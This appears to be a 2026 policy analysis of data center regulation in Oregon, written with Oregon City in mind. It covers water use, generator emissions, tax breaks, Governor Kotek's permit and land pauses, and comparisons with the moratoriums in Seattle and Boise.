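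Cooling design probably accounts for much of that gap, since size alone is unlikely to explain it. The central Oregon site uses 1.7 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 194 MW. At the same rate of water use per unit of electricity, Google's campuses in The Dalles would have drawn an average of about 960 MW in 2024, roughly 60% of the average for all of Oregon's data centers combined in 2025.

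Hillsboro's figures fit that explanation. Most data centers there recirculate their cooling water in closed loops, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026), and together they used 1.76% of the city's water in 2025, an average of about 8 million gallons per site. But the city total is incomplete because another water district supplies part of Hillsboro, according to a city fact sheet.

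A closed loop costs more to build and run. Google argues that evaporative cooling can be better for the environment where water is plentiful, because it uses less electricity, according to Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026). Using less electricity can also save water at power plants. Cochran and colleagues cite a national estimate that generating electricity for data centers consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023, compared with 17 billion for cooling at the data centers. But the power plant may be in another river basin. A city with a limited supply still has to provide the water that evaporates at data centers within its limits, and it needs the most water in summer, when rivers are low.

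Cooling also affects wastewater. Data center discharge is a small share of the flow at Hillsboro's treatment plant but a large share at The Dalles'. Cochran and colleagues describe it as chemically similar to the incoming water, apart from metals and anti-corrosion chemicals. They report that some chillers evaporate up to 80% of their water, which would leave any dissolved pollutant up to five times as concentrated in the remainder. *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026) reports that Jim Doherty, a rancher and former Morrow County commissioner, worries about this in Boardman, where nitrate already contaminates the groundwater. The risk is much lower where the source water is clean.

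### What The Dalles received for its water

In 2021 Google offered to spend $28.5 million on wells, storage tanks and pump stations for The Dalles. In return, the city promised Google large tax cuts for 15 years and a certain amount of water each year for two new data centers. Google also gave the city the groundwater rights that Google had acquired with a closed aluminum smelter, which allowed pumping of up to 3.88 million gallons a day.

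The deal included a system that stores water underground in the rainy season for use in dry months. Google says it provides the community with more than 100 million additional gallons a year, but Google's water use rose by about 115 million gallons in 2025 alone, canceling out that gain. The groundwater rights are much larger on paper, but the smelter pumped so much water under them that it helped put The Dalles on the state's list of critical groundwater areas.

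The city now wants to raise a dam in the Mount Hood National Forest and more than triple the size of its reservoir. Mayor Richard Mays told Ehrlich that Google was "really not a factor" in the plan. But the city has added only about 1,700 people in 15 years, and its 2024 water plan reserves a million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user, about the amount Google was using. The city may have wanted a bigger reservoir anyway, but it is hard to believe that its largest water customer doesn't affect how much water the city needs.

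The reservoir and other improvements would cost about $260 million over 20 years. Revenue from Google should cover almost a quarter, and the city would pay for the rest with loans and higher water rates. Daily Tidings' *Google Data Centers Used 40% of The Dalles’ Water in Oregon* reports that the city needs 7.3% more water revenue next year and would have needed 23% to 27% more without money from its tax agreement with Google. The article doesn't establish how much of the work the city would need if Google used less water.

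For years residents couldn't judge the bargain because they didn't know how much water Google used. Google called the figures a trade secret, and in 2021 the city sued *The Oregonian* to avoid releasing them. The city later settled and released the records. A reporter for the newspaper told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that Google's forecasts of its future use are still secret. The state has no total for data center water use, and Amazon, the largest operator in Oregon, does not report how much it uses.

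A data center in Oregon City would not necessarily take a third of the water supply, as Google's do in The Dalles, because that share reflects Google's cooling systems, several large buildings and a small city. A closed-loop data center like those in Hillsboro might use as little water as one ordinary industrial customer. The Dalles is more useful as a guide to negotiation. Before a city agrees to supply a project, it can ask for the cooling method, annual water use and highest daily demand, and it can decline to keep that information secret.

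### Backup generators near Boardman

Amazon has built much of its Oregon business around Boardman and is still expanding. OPB (2026) reports that it bought more than 1,000 acres nearby this year. Residents worry about exhaust from the diesel generators that provide backup power to its data centers there.

At a legislative hearing on September 8, Amazon's Courtney Lee said the company ran its generators about 12 hours a year, for testing and maintenance. Doherty told Sierra that the company was running them far longer, but did not give a number.

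Both could be right if Lee's figure is for each generator. If a campus has 50 generators and tests them one at a time for 12 hours each a year, people living nearby could hear a generator for 600 hours a year. If the company tests them all together, the noise lasts 12 hours but is much louder. The total exhaust would be about the same either way, but testing them together would raise the peak concentration in the air.

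Testing figures also leave out power failures, when every generator may have to run at once. A data center with 40 MW of backup power would generate 480 megawatt-hours a year if it tested its generators for 12 hours at full load. Running them at full load through a two-day outage would generate 1,920 megawatt-hours and burn about four times as much fuel. Exposure to the exhaust may therefore be modest in an ordinary year but serious during a long outage, particularly if it affects several campuses in the same area.

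Emissions depend on the number of generators, their size, their load and whether they have pollution controls, as well as how long they run. DEQ opened public comment in September on an air permit for another Amazon data center near Boardman, a month before the governor halted such permits. Sierra's account doesn't report any limits in that permit on running hours or tons of pollution. Without such figures, neither Amazon's 12 hours nor Doherty's objection is enough to establish whether the pollution is minor or severe.

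Oregon City would probably face a smaller version of the problem, closer to more homes. A small data center needs fewer generators than an Amazon campus, but one in a business park might have neighbors across the street. Its cooling fans can also make noise all day. The city would have no say over the air permit, but it could write noise limits into its development code and restrict generator tests to certain hours. Backup batteries, which Verrus proposes to use in Salem, would avoid most of the diesel exhaust but not the cooling noise.

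### The three tax breaks

Data centers can qualify for three state programs that reduce local property tax on new buildings and equipment. The company still pays tax on its land and existing property, and often pays the community separate fees. Albertine and Held compared the programs for the governor's advisory committee:

| Program | Length | Exemption | Data centers among current tax breaks | Open to new data centers |
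|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard enterprise zone | up to 3 years for data centers | full | 20 of 156 | no |
| Long-term rural enterprise zone | up to 15 years | full | 12 of 17 | yes |
| Strategic Investment Program | 15 years | partial | 2 of 17 | yes |

The limit for data centers is three years, but Hillsboro gives three to five years for its agreements. The reason for the difference is unclear.

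House Bill 4084 closed only the standard zones to new data centers, beginning in early June 2026. The pause lasts until 90 days after the legislature's 2027 session ends, according to *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), an article by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises developers. If lawmakers adjourn at the end of June, what people often call a one-year pause will continue until late September, almost 16 months after it began. Companies approved earlier keep their tax breaks, including those that filed Hillsboro's 17 applications before the deadline.

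The law also left out the programs with the longest terms. Data centers hold most of the current tax breaks in long-term rural zones, as well as 10 of the 13 that local governments have authorized but that have not started. A full 15-year exemption is far more generous than a three-year one, unless a company can renew the shorter exemption each time it buys new equipment.

### What the tax breaks cost

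According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Oregon tax breaks save technology companies more than $450 million a year. These savings are a public loss only when a company would have built in Oregon anyway, because the state would have collected nothing from a company that built elsewhere. Tax breaks were only one of the industry's reasons for choosing Oregon, so some of the $450 million probably paid for investment the state would have received without them.

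In The Dalles, Google receives a 92% discount on the property tax for its data centers and paid $7.3 million in 2025, including a community service fee, Ehrlich reports. Daily Tidings gives $13 million for Google's taxes without explaining what that includes. If the $7.3 million is the remaining 8%, the full tax would be about $91 million a year and the discount about $84 million. The actual discount is probably somewhat lower, because part of the payment was a fee.

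Google employs about 200 people in The Dalles. The $84 million annual tax discount would come to $420,000 per job, more than most employers could justify paying someone to do the job. Jobs alone are therefore a weak argument for a large tax break, although this comparison leaves out construction work and local suppliers.

Tax revenue is a better argument for data centers, provided they pay it. Cochran and colleagues note that data centers need few city services relative to the tax revenue they generate. A campus that pays full property tax could help a city's budget even with few employees. Doherty thinks the tax breaks undo much of that benefit in Morrow County. He dismissed Amazon's community investments because the company was "paying you 10 cents on the dollar" and giving back another 10 cents.

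McNamara (2026) writes in *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* that the advisory committee's December report recommends cutting incentives for future data centers by 50%. Companies would also pay a school support fee equal to 30% of the property tax they would owe without an incentive. If that tax were $10 million, the fee would be $3 million.

The committee also wants the length of an exemption to reflect the expected life of the property. If an exemption lasts as long as the servers do, the company can replace them before paying any tax on them. An exemption that ends while the servers still have value gives the community some revenue, though less each year as they age.

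Oregon City has more control over property tax breaks than over electricity rates or air permits. The most generous enterprise zones are for rural areas, so Oregon City, on the edge of Portland, is unlikely to qualify for one, and the standard zones are closed until at least the fall of 2027. The Strategic Investment Program is still open, but a company would have to seek an agreement, as Google did with The Dalles and Wasco County. Without an agreement, a new data center in Oregon City would owe property tax from the start. The amount would depend mainly on the value of its servers, so a small data center would pay far less than a campus like Google's.

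## The State of Oregon's own pauses

Oregon City has no say over air permits, which the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality issues. In October 2026 Governor Tina Kotek told the department to stop approving them for data centers until July 2027. The order probably blocked more construction than any city's moratorium. It was also a change of course for Kotek, who had said in August that the state lacked the authority to impose a statewide moratorium.

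### The advisory committee's narrow assignment

Kotek's Data Center Advisory Committee has seven members, including a law professor, several people from the energy industry and Dan Dorran, who chairs Umatilla County's commission and supports data centers. Kotek asked them to recommend rules that would let the state pursue economic development while keeping utility costs and environmental effects sustainable, according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee.

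The committee finished its public deliberations on August 4. Co-chair Margaret Hoffmann said it would not recommend a moratorium because "that was not our charge", according to States Newsroom's *Kotek data center advisors say no moratoriums, call for more state-local partnership* (2026). The committee declined to consider whether a moratorium was a good idea.

Members were more interested in what the state could get from the industry in return. They discussed requiring developers to build large batteries or clean power plants that would serve nearby communities as well as the data centers. Prineville's city manager, Steve Forrester, told them unemployment there had reached 20% after the timber mills closed in the 1990s and then fallen to 6% after Facebook's data centers began arriving in 2010. The data centers probably helped, but the comparison covers many years and a national recovery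 from recession, so it doesn't show how much of the drop they caused.

The committee dismissed concerns about water, reasoning that many data centers recycle it and that the average one uses much less than a large irrigated farm. Members did not discuss Google's share of the supply in The Dalles or the polluted groundwater near Amazon's campuses. That was a significant omission, because a city can't judge from a statewide average whether its own wells and treatment plant can serve a particular project.

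The committee was supposed to produce a cost-benefit analysis by mid-September and a final report in October. Instead, on September 10 it published 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions" and invited comments until October 24 (Baumhardt, 2026, *Nine months in, Kotek’s Data Center Advisory Committee shares many questions*). Kotek issued both of her data center orders before she had the committee's recommendations.

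### Kotek's support for local moratoriums

On July 30, Kotek cancelled the sale of state land for the Verrus project in Salem (Dake, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center*). A week later, she endorsed "locally-set moratoriums" that would last until the legislature could consider new laws in 2027. *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*, the announcement from the Oregon Governor's Office, says the state "lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium" but gives no legal explanation. The likely reason is that cities and counties issue land use permits, and the moratorium statute sets out how local governments can suspend those permits but provides no way for a governor to do so.

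Cities would have had trouble following Kotek's advice. The legislature convenes in January and may not finish until the end of June, while a compelling-need moratorium on urban land lasts 120 days. Woodburn voted in mid-September and would need a full six-month extension for its moratorium to last until July 12, 2027. After *Kovash*, a city also could not safely justify a moratorium by saying it was waiting for new state law, which was Kotek's reason.

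### The polls and the governor's race

Kotek's position changed during a re-election campaign in which data centers were very unpopular. DHM Research, a polling firm in Lake Oswego, surveyed 600 registered voters by phone and online from July 23 to 28. It gave them ten policies that Oregon officials might adopt and asked whether they supported or opposed each one. DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) gives these results for the two about data centers:

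| Policy | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction" | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| Offer tax breaks to bring in AI data centers, along with their construction and technology jobs | 21% | 73% | 6% |

Support for a halt was well above half, even allowing for the margin of error of 4 percentage points. Almost half of all respondents supported it strongly.

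Some news reports have misstated the question or its result. Brannan's article on the Washington County election describes the 66% as people who wanted cities to ban data center construction, but the question was about a temporary halt and did not mention cities. KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* gives the figure as 36%, almost certainly a typing error. The question also did not specify how long the halt would last and covered only AI data centers, so a city can't use the result to judge whether voters would support a pause on a bank's server building.

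Some of the support seems to come from a dislike of AI itself. DHM Research's *Oregonians Want Limits on Data Centers and AI* reports that 81% of people with a negative view of AI supported the halt, compared with 40% of those with a positive view. City rules on noise, water or location would do little to satisfy voters whose main objection is to AI.

A later poll for OPB produced a similar result. Nearly two thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban, OPB reported in October.

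Kotek's Republican opponent, State Senator Christine Drazan, attacked her for supporting tax breaks that data centers use. Kotek had opposed the 2026 pause on some of those tax breaks before signing it into law. She criticized Drazan for voting against the POWER Act. In late August Drazan supported communities that chose not to host data centers but opposed an "arbitrary moratorium", according to OPB's *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (2026). By late October both candidates favored a moratorium.

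The Associated Press called the governor's race for Kotek early on November 4, the reported date of Oregon City's vote (*Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon*, 2026). *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek projected to win re-election* (VanderHart and Dake, 2026) reported early returns of 51.8% for Kotek and 45.5% for Drazan. The candidates had ended up on the same side on a moratorium, and Kotek had campaigned on homelessness, mental health and education, so the result did not show whether voters supported one. Its main effect on data center policy was to keep in office the governor who had ordered the pauses.

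### The pause on state land

At a rally outside the state capitol on September 8, Kotek said she supported a moratorium until the state could ensure that data centers were built "on our terms". The organizers, who included Food & Water Watch, Columbia Riverkeeper and the eastern Oregon nonprofit Oregon Rural Action, wanted a three-year halt. States Newsroom reported that Kotek did not endorse that length. Some in the crowd called on her to declare a state of emergency.

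Governor Kotek announced a smaller step that she could take without the legislature, requiring state agencies to stop work on unapproved requests to buy, lease or cross state land for a data center. The Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land* gives the end date as July 1, 2027, unless the governor or legislature acts sooner. Kotek's chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, gave agencies until September 14 to report any pending requests, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026).

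The legal basis for this order is that the state owns the land, and an owner can generally decline to sell or lease it. For the same reason, the order doesn't apply to private land or to deals the state had already approved.

The order seems not to have stopped any projects at first. Kotek's office later said no state agency was considering a data center on state property, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). Local officials in eastern Oregon, where Amazon buys its own land, told Sierra they did not expect Kotek's push to slow construction there. The order could still affect a project on private land if its power line or water pipe has to cross state property, because the pause includes easements and rights-of-way.

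### The order to DEQ

Kotek's second order, which covered private land, came in an October 9 letter to DEQ's director, Leah Feldon. Kotek told the agency to issue no air or water pollution permits for new data centers or expansions until July. She also told it to stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). A data center that sends its wastewater to a city treatment plant may not need its own water permit, so the instruction about city permits closed a possible way around the pause.

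Kotek wrote that the pause would give her time to consider the committee's recommendations and the legislature time to change the law in 2027. She did not announce the pause. The public learned of her letter when Oregon Rural Action circulated it on October 13, the day of the final debate between Kotek and Drazan.

The DCD trade press article *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* called the result a "de facto data center moratorium". That description is reasonable for large projects, because a hyperscale campus has so many diesel generators that its developer needs an air permit before building. Withholding the permit therefore has much the same effect as banning construction. Kaleb Lay, policy director at Oregon Rural Action, expected data center development to pause until the legislature had a chance to act.

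The order is still narrower than a true moratorium:

- Data centers that already have their permits can keep operating, and companies can finish building those with permits in hand.
- A small data center with few generators may not need an air permit.
- Developers can still file land use applications with cities and counties.
- DEQ keeps working on draft permits until they reach the public comment stage, according to agency spokesperson Antony Sparrow.

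Some developers will lose less time because DEQ prepares drafts. If an application would have taken DEQ until spring to draft anyway, the pause might delay the developer by only a few months. The delay is longer for a project that had already reached public comment, as an Amazon data center near Boardman had in September. Residents had sent dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing on an Amazon permit in Boardman, and 700 people had signed a petition for one.

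It is also unclear whether the order covers every permit. OPB's first article describes a pause on all air and water pollution permits, but Kotek's office later referred to "certain air and water permits within the agency's administrative authority". The later wording could be a legal precaution, or it could mean DEQ must still issue some permits.

### Umatilla's objections

Officials in eastern and central Oregon told OPB that the October order had blindsided them. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, also said Kotek had acted "without meaningful stakeholder engagement" and that the pause would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones.

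The complaint about process is justified. The order affected local budgets and construction jobs, yet Kotek gave no public notice and held no hearing. Hillsboro and Woodburn had to hold hearings before adopting pauses that applied only within their city limits.

The city of Umatilla, on the Columbia River, responded on October 20 by declaring an emergency over "the threat of widespread financial loss". City Manager Dave Stockdale wrote that the city should not have to wait until companies had abandoned investments and workers had lost their jobs. The council hoped the declaration would persuade Kotek to reverse the order, rally other communities with data centers and prepare the way for legal action. Few residents came to the meeting. One of them, Mary Cahill, wondered whether the town had come to rely too much on data center money.

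The estimates of what Umatilla could lose vary widely:

| Estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| City, October | $2.5 million a year | tax payments |
| City, October | $12 million | water system improvements |
| City and county, November | more than $1.2 billion | additional private investment under negotiation |

A fourth figure, $5 billion in private funding, appears in the headline of *Oregon city declares 'state of emergency' after statewide ban* (Udinmwen, 2026). The billions are much larger than the other figures because they measure what companies might spend on buildings and equipment. Only part of it would reach local workers, businesses or governments.

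The tax figure is the best guide to the pause's effect on the city's own budget. If the pause delayed $2.5 million a year in payments by nine months, the city would lose about $1.9 million. The city's main fear is that a company would give up on Umatilla and build in another state, which would cause a much larger loss. The city manager has said bankruptcy is not a possibility.

Oregon Rural Action questions whether the public can trust local governments' accounts of the industry. Through public records requests, it found that Umatilla, Umatilla County and seven other local governments in the area had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026). The agreements renew automatically every three years and remain in force for five years after either side ends them. In 2017, an Amazon representative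 refused to give the city of Hermiston wastewater data unless the city signed one. Amazon has committed to stopping its use of such agreements.

The agreements make it hard for residents to weigh the promised revenue against the water a data center would use and the wastewater it would produce, though they don't prove that Umatilla's estimates are wrong.

### The court petition

On November 11 the city and Umatilla County asked a circuit court to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits. Their lawyers argue that Kotek did not change, suspend or repeal any DEQ rule, so the agency must still judge each application on its merits. They call the order a "categorical suspension". DEQ declined to comment on the petition. Kotek's office had earlier said the pause was within the agency's administrative authority.

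The case will probably depend on how much control a governor has over the timing of an agency's decisions. The state can argue that governors routinely set priorities for agencies, that the pause has an end date, and that DEQ has not denied anyone a permit. A few months' delay might look like ordinary administration, especially while DEQ continues to draft permits.

Still, the petitioners have a serious argument. The order singles out an industry, not a type or amount of pollution, so a factory with the same generators as a data center could still get a permit. Kotek's statements may also hurt the state's case. She had said repeatedly that she could not order a statewide moratorium without the legislature, and the petitioners can argue that she then used pollution permits to impose one. The state's best answer is probably that a developer who needs no DEQ permit can still build, but that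 exception won't help many of the largest projects.

No ruling has been confirmed. If the city and county win, DEQ will have to resume work on the permits, but the pause on state land and the cities' moratoriums will continue. If the court takes until July to decide, DEQ's pause may end before the ruling, much as local moratoriums have expired during appeals to LUBA.

### Plans for the 2027 legislature

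The legislature can adopt the statewide moratorium that Kotek said she could not. In early August, Senators Jeff Golden and Courtney Neron Misslin and Representatives Lesly Muñoz and Farrah Chaichi, all Democrats, announced a proposal for a three-year halt. They cited energy and water demand, lost farmland, tax fairness and the industry's secrecy, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (2026). Supporters include the Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, conservation groups and farm owners.

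Earlier in the year, Golden had tried and failed to exclude data centers from all of Oregon's property tax incentives. "It was a mild proposal that was treated as radical six months ago," Golden said in August. By then 15 other states had proposed moratoriums, but only New York had adopted one, a one-year pause on data centers that use 20 MW or more.

Oregon's proposal might also apply only to large data centers, but the minimum size is unclear. A minimum like New York's would exempt the smaller facilities that are most likely to fit in Oregon City.

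By late November, more than a dozen legislators had proposed competing measures, ranging from higher taxes to the three-year halt, according to Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026). Kotek had promised her own bill but had not released details, according to Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026).

The advisory committee gave lawmakers another plan in its final report in December. The committee recommends halving tax breaks, banning nondisclosure agreements, requiring data centers to report their water use in detail and creating a state office to oversee the industry, according to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026). It also wants to protect prime farmland and require data centers to use 100% clean energy, according to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy, Farmland Loss* (2026).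 Data centers use a quarter of the state's electricity, according to the same article.

The water reports follow from the committee's discussions in August, when members treated water demand as a minor issue but largely agreed that figures on water and energy use should be easier to find. The reports would let a city compare a developer's forecast with actual use at similar data centers. A ban on nondisclosure agreements would help prevent a repeat of the secrecy in Salem.

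Lawmakers could adopt both the committee's plan to regulate new data centers and the three-year moratorium on them, using the moratorium to give agencies time to write the new rules. Kotek's pauses end in July 2027. Unless a new law is in force by then or Kotek extends the order, DEQ could approve permits it drafted during the pause before any of the new rules apply.

### What a city moratorium adds

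A city moratorium works at a different stage of a project from either of Kotek's orders:

| Pause | What it blocks | What it leaves open | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| State land | new sales, leases and easements for data centers | private land and deals already approved | July 1, 2027 |
| DEQ permits | new air and water permits for data centers | land use applications and projects that need no DEQ permit | July 2027 |
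| City moratorium on urban land | new land use applications inside the city | applications already filed and sites outside the city | after 120 days, unless the city extends it |

A city moratorium mainly gives the city control over which rules apply to a project. Suppose a developer files a land use application in January 2027 in a city with no moratorium. The DEQ pause prevents the developer from getting an air permit, but the city must still review the application under the code in effect when the developer filed. DEQ can draft the air permit in the meantime. By July the developer could have the city's approval and need only the final steps at DEQ, even if the city adopted stricter rules in the spring.

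If the same city has a moratorium, it can refuse to accept the January application. The developer has to wait until the moratorium ends, and any new rules the city has finished by then will apply.

If Oregon City's moratorium began on the reported date, it ends on March 4, 2027, almost four months before the DEQ pause ends in July. A developer could file during those months under whatever code the city had then. To prevent that, the city would need to finish its new rules by March or extend the moratorium.

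A city moratorium also stays in effect if a court strikes down the DEQ order, and it can stop data centers that need no state permit. The state has already blocked construction of hyperscale campuses for now, so the city's pause mostly determines which standards their developers will have to meet. The city's moratorium may be the only thing stopping a small data center on private land in a business park.

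## Seattle and Boise

Oregon law requires a city to wait 45 days before adopting a moratorium and usually limits one like Oregon City's to 120 days at first. Cities in Washington and Idaho can adopt a moratorium within days and keep it in place for about six months to a year. In June 2026, Seattle stopped taking applications for large data centers for one year. Boise's council adopted its moratorium six days after the reported Oregon City vote.

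### Seattle's moratorium

In the spring of 2026, Seattle residents learned that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city's electric utility, about building five large data centers. Together they could have drawn up to 369 MW, about as much as 300,000 homes, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Washington's legislature had just failed to pass a bill that would have made data centers pay their own grid costs, Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Two of the four companies later withdrew.

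GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI* reports that more than 50 people testified at the Seattle City Council's June 9 meeting and none spoke in favor of data centers. Many wanted a permanent ban. The council voted unanimously for the moratorium, and Mayor Katie Wilson signed it on June 11.

Seattle's *Ordinance 127447* (2026) defines a data center as a facility that mainly houses computers and handles digital data, has a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and generally needs an uninterruptible power supply. That threshold differs slightly from 20 megawatts (MW), though many people treat them as the same. Megavolt-amperes measure all the power the wiring has to carry, while megawatts measure only the part that does useful work. If 95% does useful work, 20 MVA is 19 MW.

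The limit was well below the average size of the five proposals that had alarmed residents, about 74 MW, but high enough to exempt the roughly 30 data centers already operating in the city. Councilmember Eddie Lin, a sponsor of the ordinance, wanted to protect the smaller facilities that process data for 911 call centers, hospitals and universities. Each existing data center can also expand by up to 20 MVA. A 15 MVA data center could therefore grow to 35 MVA during the moratorium, although a developer could not apply to build a new one that size.

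Unlike Seattle's limit, Hillsboro's depends partly on how much of a site the servers take up, so Seattle would accept a stand-alone 15 MW data center that Hillsboro would refuse. Seattle's definition doesn't specify whether two adjacent 15 MVA buildings planned by one company would count as one facility, so city staff would have to decide.

### What Washington law allows

Seattle used Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.70A.390 Moratoria, interim zoning controls*, which lets a city adopt a moratorium and hold the public hearing afterward, within 60 days. The law also requires findings of fact that justify the moratorium, but a city can write them after the hearing. Seattle included its findings in the ordinance, stating that large data centers "may" exceed the capacity of the city's infrastructure and affect residents' health. Those findings would probably not satisfy Oregon's compelling-need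 test.

A Washington moratorium can last six months, or up to a year if the city has a work plan, according to MRSC's *Development Regulations and Zoning*, a guide for local governments. Seattle adopted a work plan and a 365-day moratorium, which runs until June 11, 2027. The council's announcement mentions one possible six-month extension, but the ordinance allows "one or more". The parallel statute for cities, Washington State Legislature's *RCW 35.63.200*, requires another public hearing for a renewal. Washington cities can therefore act faster than Oregon cities and have less pressure to finish their new rules.

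Spokane City Council (2026) also voted on June 22 for an immediate one-year moratorium on building permit applications for new data centers throughout the city.

State law required no advance notice, but Seattle debated the bill in public for weeks before the vote, which gave developers time to file applications. Councilmembers introduced the bill on May 19, according to Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026), the bill's legislative record. Ten days later, Digital Realty, which also operates in Hillsboro, applied to build a data center downtown. The company told KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, that the building would serve hundreds of businesses and was "not an AI data center".

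Whether Digital Realty can continue its project is unconfirmed. The moratorium stops the city from accepting, processing or approving applications, and the ordinance doesn't exempt those already filed. A spokesperson for the permitting department told KIRO 7 that the project could go ahead if all its paperwork and permits were in place before the moratorium began. The mayor signed the ordinance only 13 days after Digital Realty applied, so the company probably could not meet that condition. The moratorium doesn't apply if the building needs 20 MVA or less. If it needs more, the dispute could end up in court. In Oregon, filing the application would have protected the company from later zoning changes.

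### The studies

Seattle's council passed Resolution 32204 along with its moratorium. The resolution, sponsored by Councilmember Debora Juarez, directs city departments and the mayor's office to study how large data centers affect the electrical grid, water use, utility rates, land use, jobs and public health. Councilmember Bob Kettle expanded the study to include how government, health care and education rely on the data centers Seattle already has. He pointed to a downtown data center that heats half a dozen nearby buildings.

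The deadlines are in the ordinance's work plan:

| Department | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle City Light | electricity rates and policies that keep other customers from paying for data centers | July 1, 2026 |
| Seattle Public Utilities | the same for water, including use of non-potable water for cooling | October 30, 2026 |
| Construction and Inspections | zoning and building standards, including spacing between data centers | January 2027 |
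| Sustainability and Environment | a framework for community benefits, with noise, pollution and labor standards | February 1, 2027 |

The council expects to act on the zoning rules by March 2027, about three months before the moratorium ends. It is unconfirmed whether the two utilities met their deadlines.

Seattle has more control over the outcome than Oregon City would, because it owns its electric utility. Its council was already planning to vote in June on a separate rate for large new customers. Seattle City Light (2026) describes terms that require large data centers to invest in conservation and use less power when demand peaks. The state Public Utility Commission decides such rates and terms for Oregon City's utility.

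### The case against Seattle's pause

*Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an August opinion article in The Seattle Times, accepted that the council's concerns were legitimate but argued that each had a narrower remedy. Electricity rates could make data centers pay their full costs, water standards could limit their water use, and zoning could address noise and location. The article also argued that the city could have done its studies without refusing any applications.

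That argument is persuasive for electricity. City Light's proposal was due three weeks after the vote, and the council could have set the new rate without a moratorium. The argument is weaker for noise and location, because the zoning proposal was not due until January and developers could have applied under the old rules in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Anchorage, Alaska, took the narrower approach of requiring data centers to obtain a conditional use permit, which involves proof of utility capacity and limits on noise.

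The article also makes an economic case. In Grant County, in central Washington, seven of the ten largest taxpayers are data centers, six of them in the town of Quincy. The ten paid $54 million in 2025, nearly 1,300% more than before the industry arrived. Quincy used the larger tax base to build a high school, a hospital and a fire station. The article also cites a Brookings Institution analysis of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. Private employment in those counties rose 4% to 5% over five to six years.

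These results don't transfer easily to Seattle. Quincy is a small farming town where a few large buildings can transform the tax base. Seattle already has a large technology industry and about 30 data centers, so a few more could not plausibly raise employment by 4%. The article's warning that distant data centers would slow AI services for Seattle residents is weaker still, because a signal can travel to Quincy and back over optical fiber in a few thousandths of a second.

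Opponents of moratoriums also argue that restricting data centers helps China compete in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. One city's pause has little effect on that competition, because the largest AI campuses can each draw 1,000 MW, nearly three times the total for all five Seattle proposals.

### Boise's pause on "mega data centers"

Mayor Lauren McLean proposed Boise's moratorium on November 6, three days after the midterm elections. The council held a hearing and approved it on November 10, with immediate effect. McLean said she was "pulling the emergency brake" because Idaho had no statewide moratorium, Greenwood reports. The city warned of unprecedented demand for electricity, water and land, along with noise, heat and emissions.

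The length of Boise's pause and the size at which a data center counts as "mega" are unconfirmed. Without that size, it is unclear whether Boise exempted small data centers, as Seattle did, or set a much higher limit.

Boise's pause was preventive because the city had no applications for mega data centers, but developers were interested in the area. Meta opened a data center near Kuna, southwest of Boise, on September 3. Rhea Data has applied to build a 4-million-square-foot data center on federal land just southeast of Boise, along with a natural gas power plant, according to *4 million square foot data center proposed on public land near Boise* (Dawson, 2026). The data center would be almost as large as the central Oregon site that uses 194 MW on average.

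McCandless reports in *Data center project highlights concerns on public land use* that Boise officials oppose the Rhea Data project, which is in early planning with the federal Bureau of Land Management. The new moratorium doesn't let them stop the project, because it covers only land within the city limits. The project is stronger evidence that a developer might look for a site in Boise than that the moratorium will have much effect.

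### What Idaho law allows

Idaho has two kinds of moratorium, and both require a city to find in writing that there is an "imminent peril to the public health, safety, or welfare". Under the Idaho Legislature's *Emergency ordinances and moratoriums*, a city can give whatever shortened notice of a hearing it finds practical and adopt an emergency moratorium for up to 182 days. The city can't renew it and must wait at least a year before imposing the same emergency restrictions again.

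The Idaho Legislature's *Interim ordinances and moratoriums* provides the alternative for a city already preparing a change to its plan. This alternative requires the ordinary notice and hearing but can last up to a year.

| | Washington | Idaho, emergency | Idaho, interim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | can come up to 60 days after the vote | before the vote, with shortened notice | before the vote, with ordinary notice |
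| Required finding | facts that justify the pause | imminent peril | imminent peril and a plan change in preparation |
| Longest first term | six months, or one year with a work plan | 182 days | one year |
| To continue | six-month renewals | an interim or regular ordinance | a regular ordinance |

Boise probably used the emergency law, since the vote came four days after the proposal. If so, its pause can last no later than May 11, 2027. The city could then adopt an interim ordinance for up to another year, after ordinary notice and a hearing. If it instead used the interim law from the start, the pause can last until November 2027.

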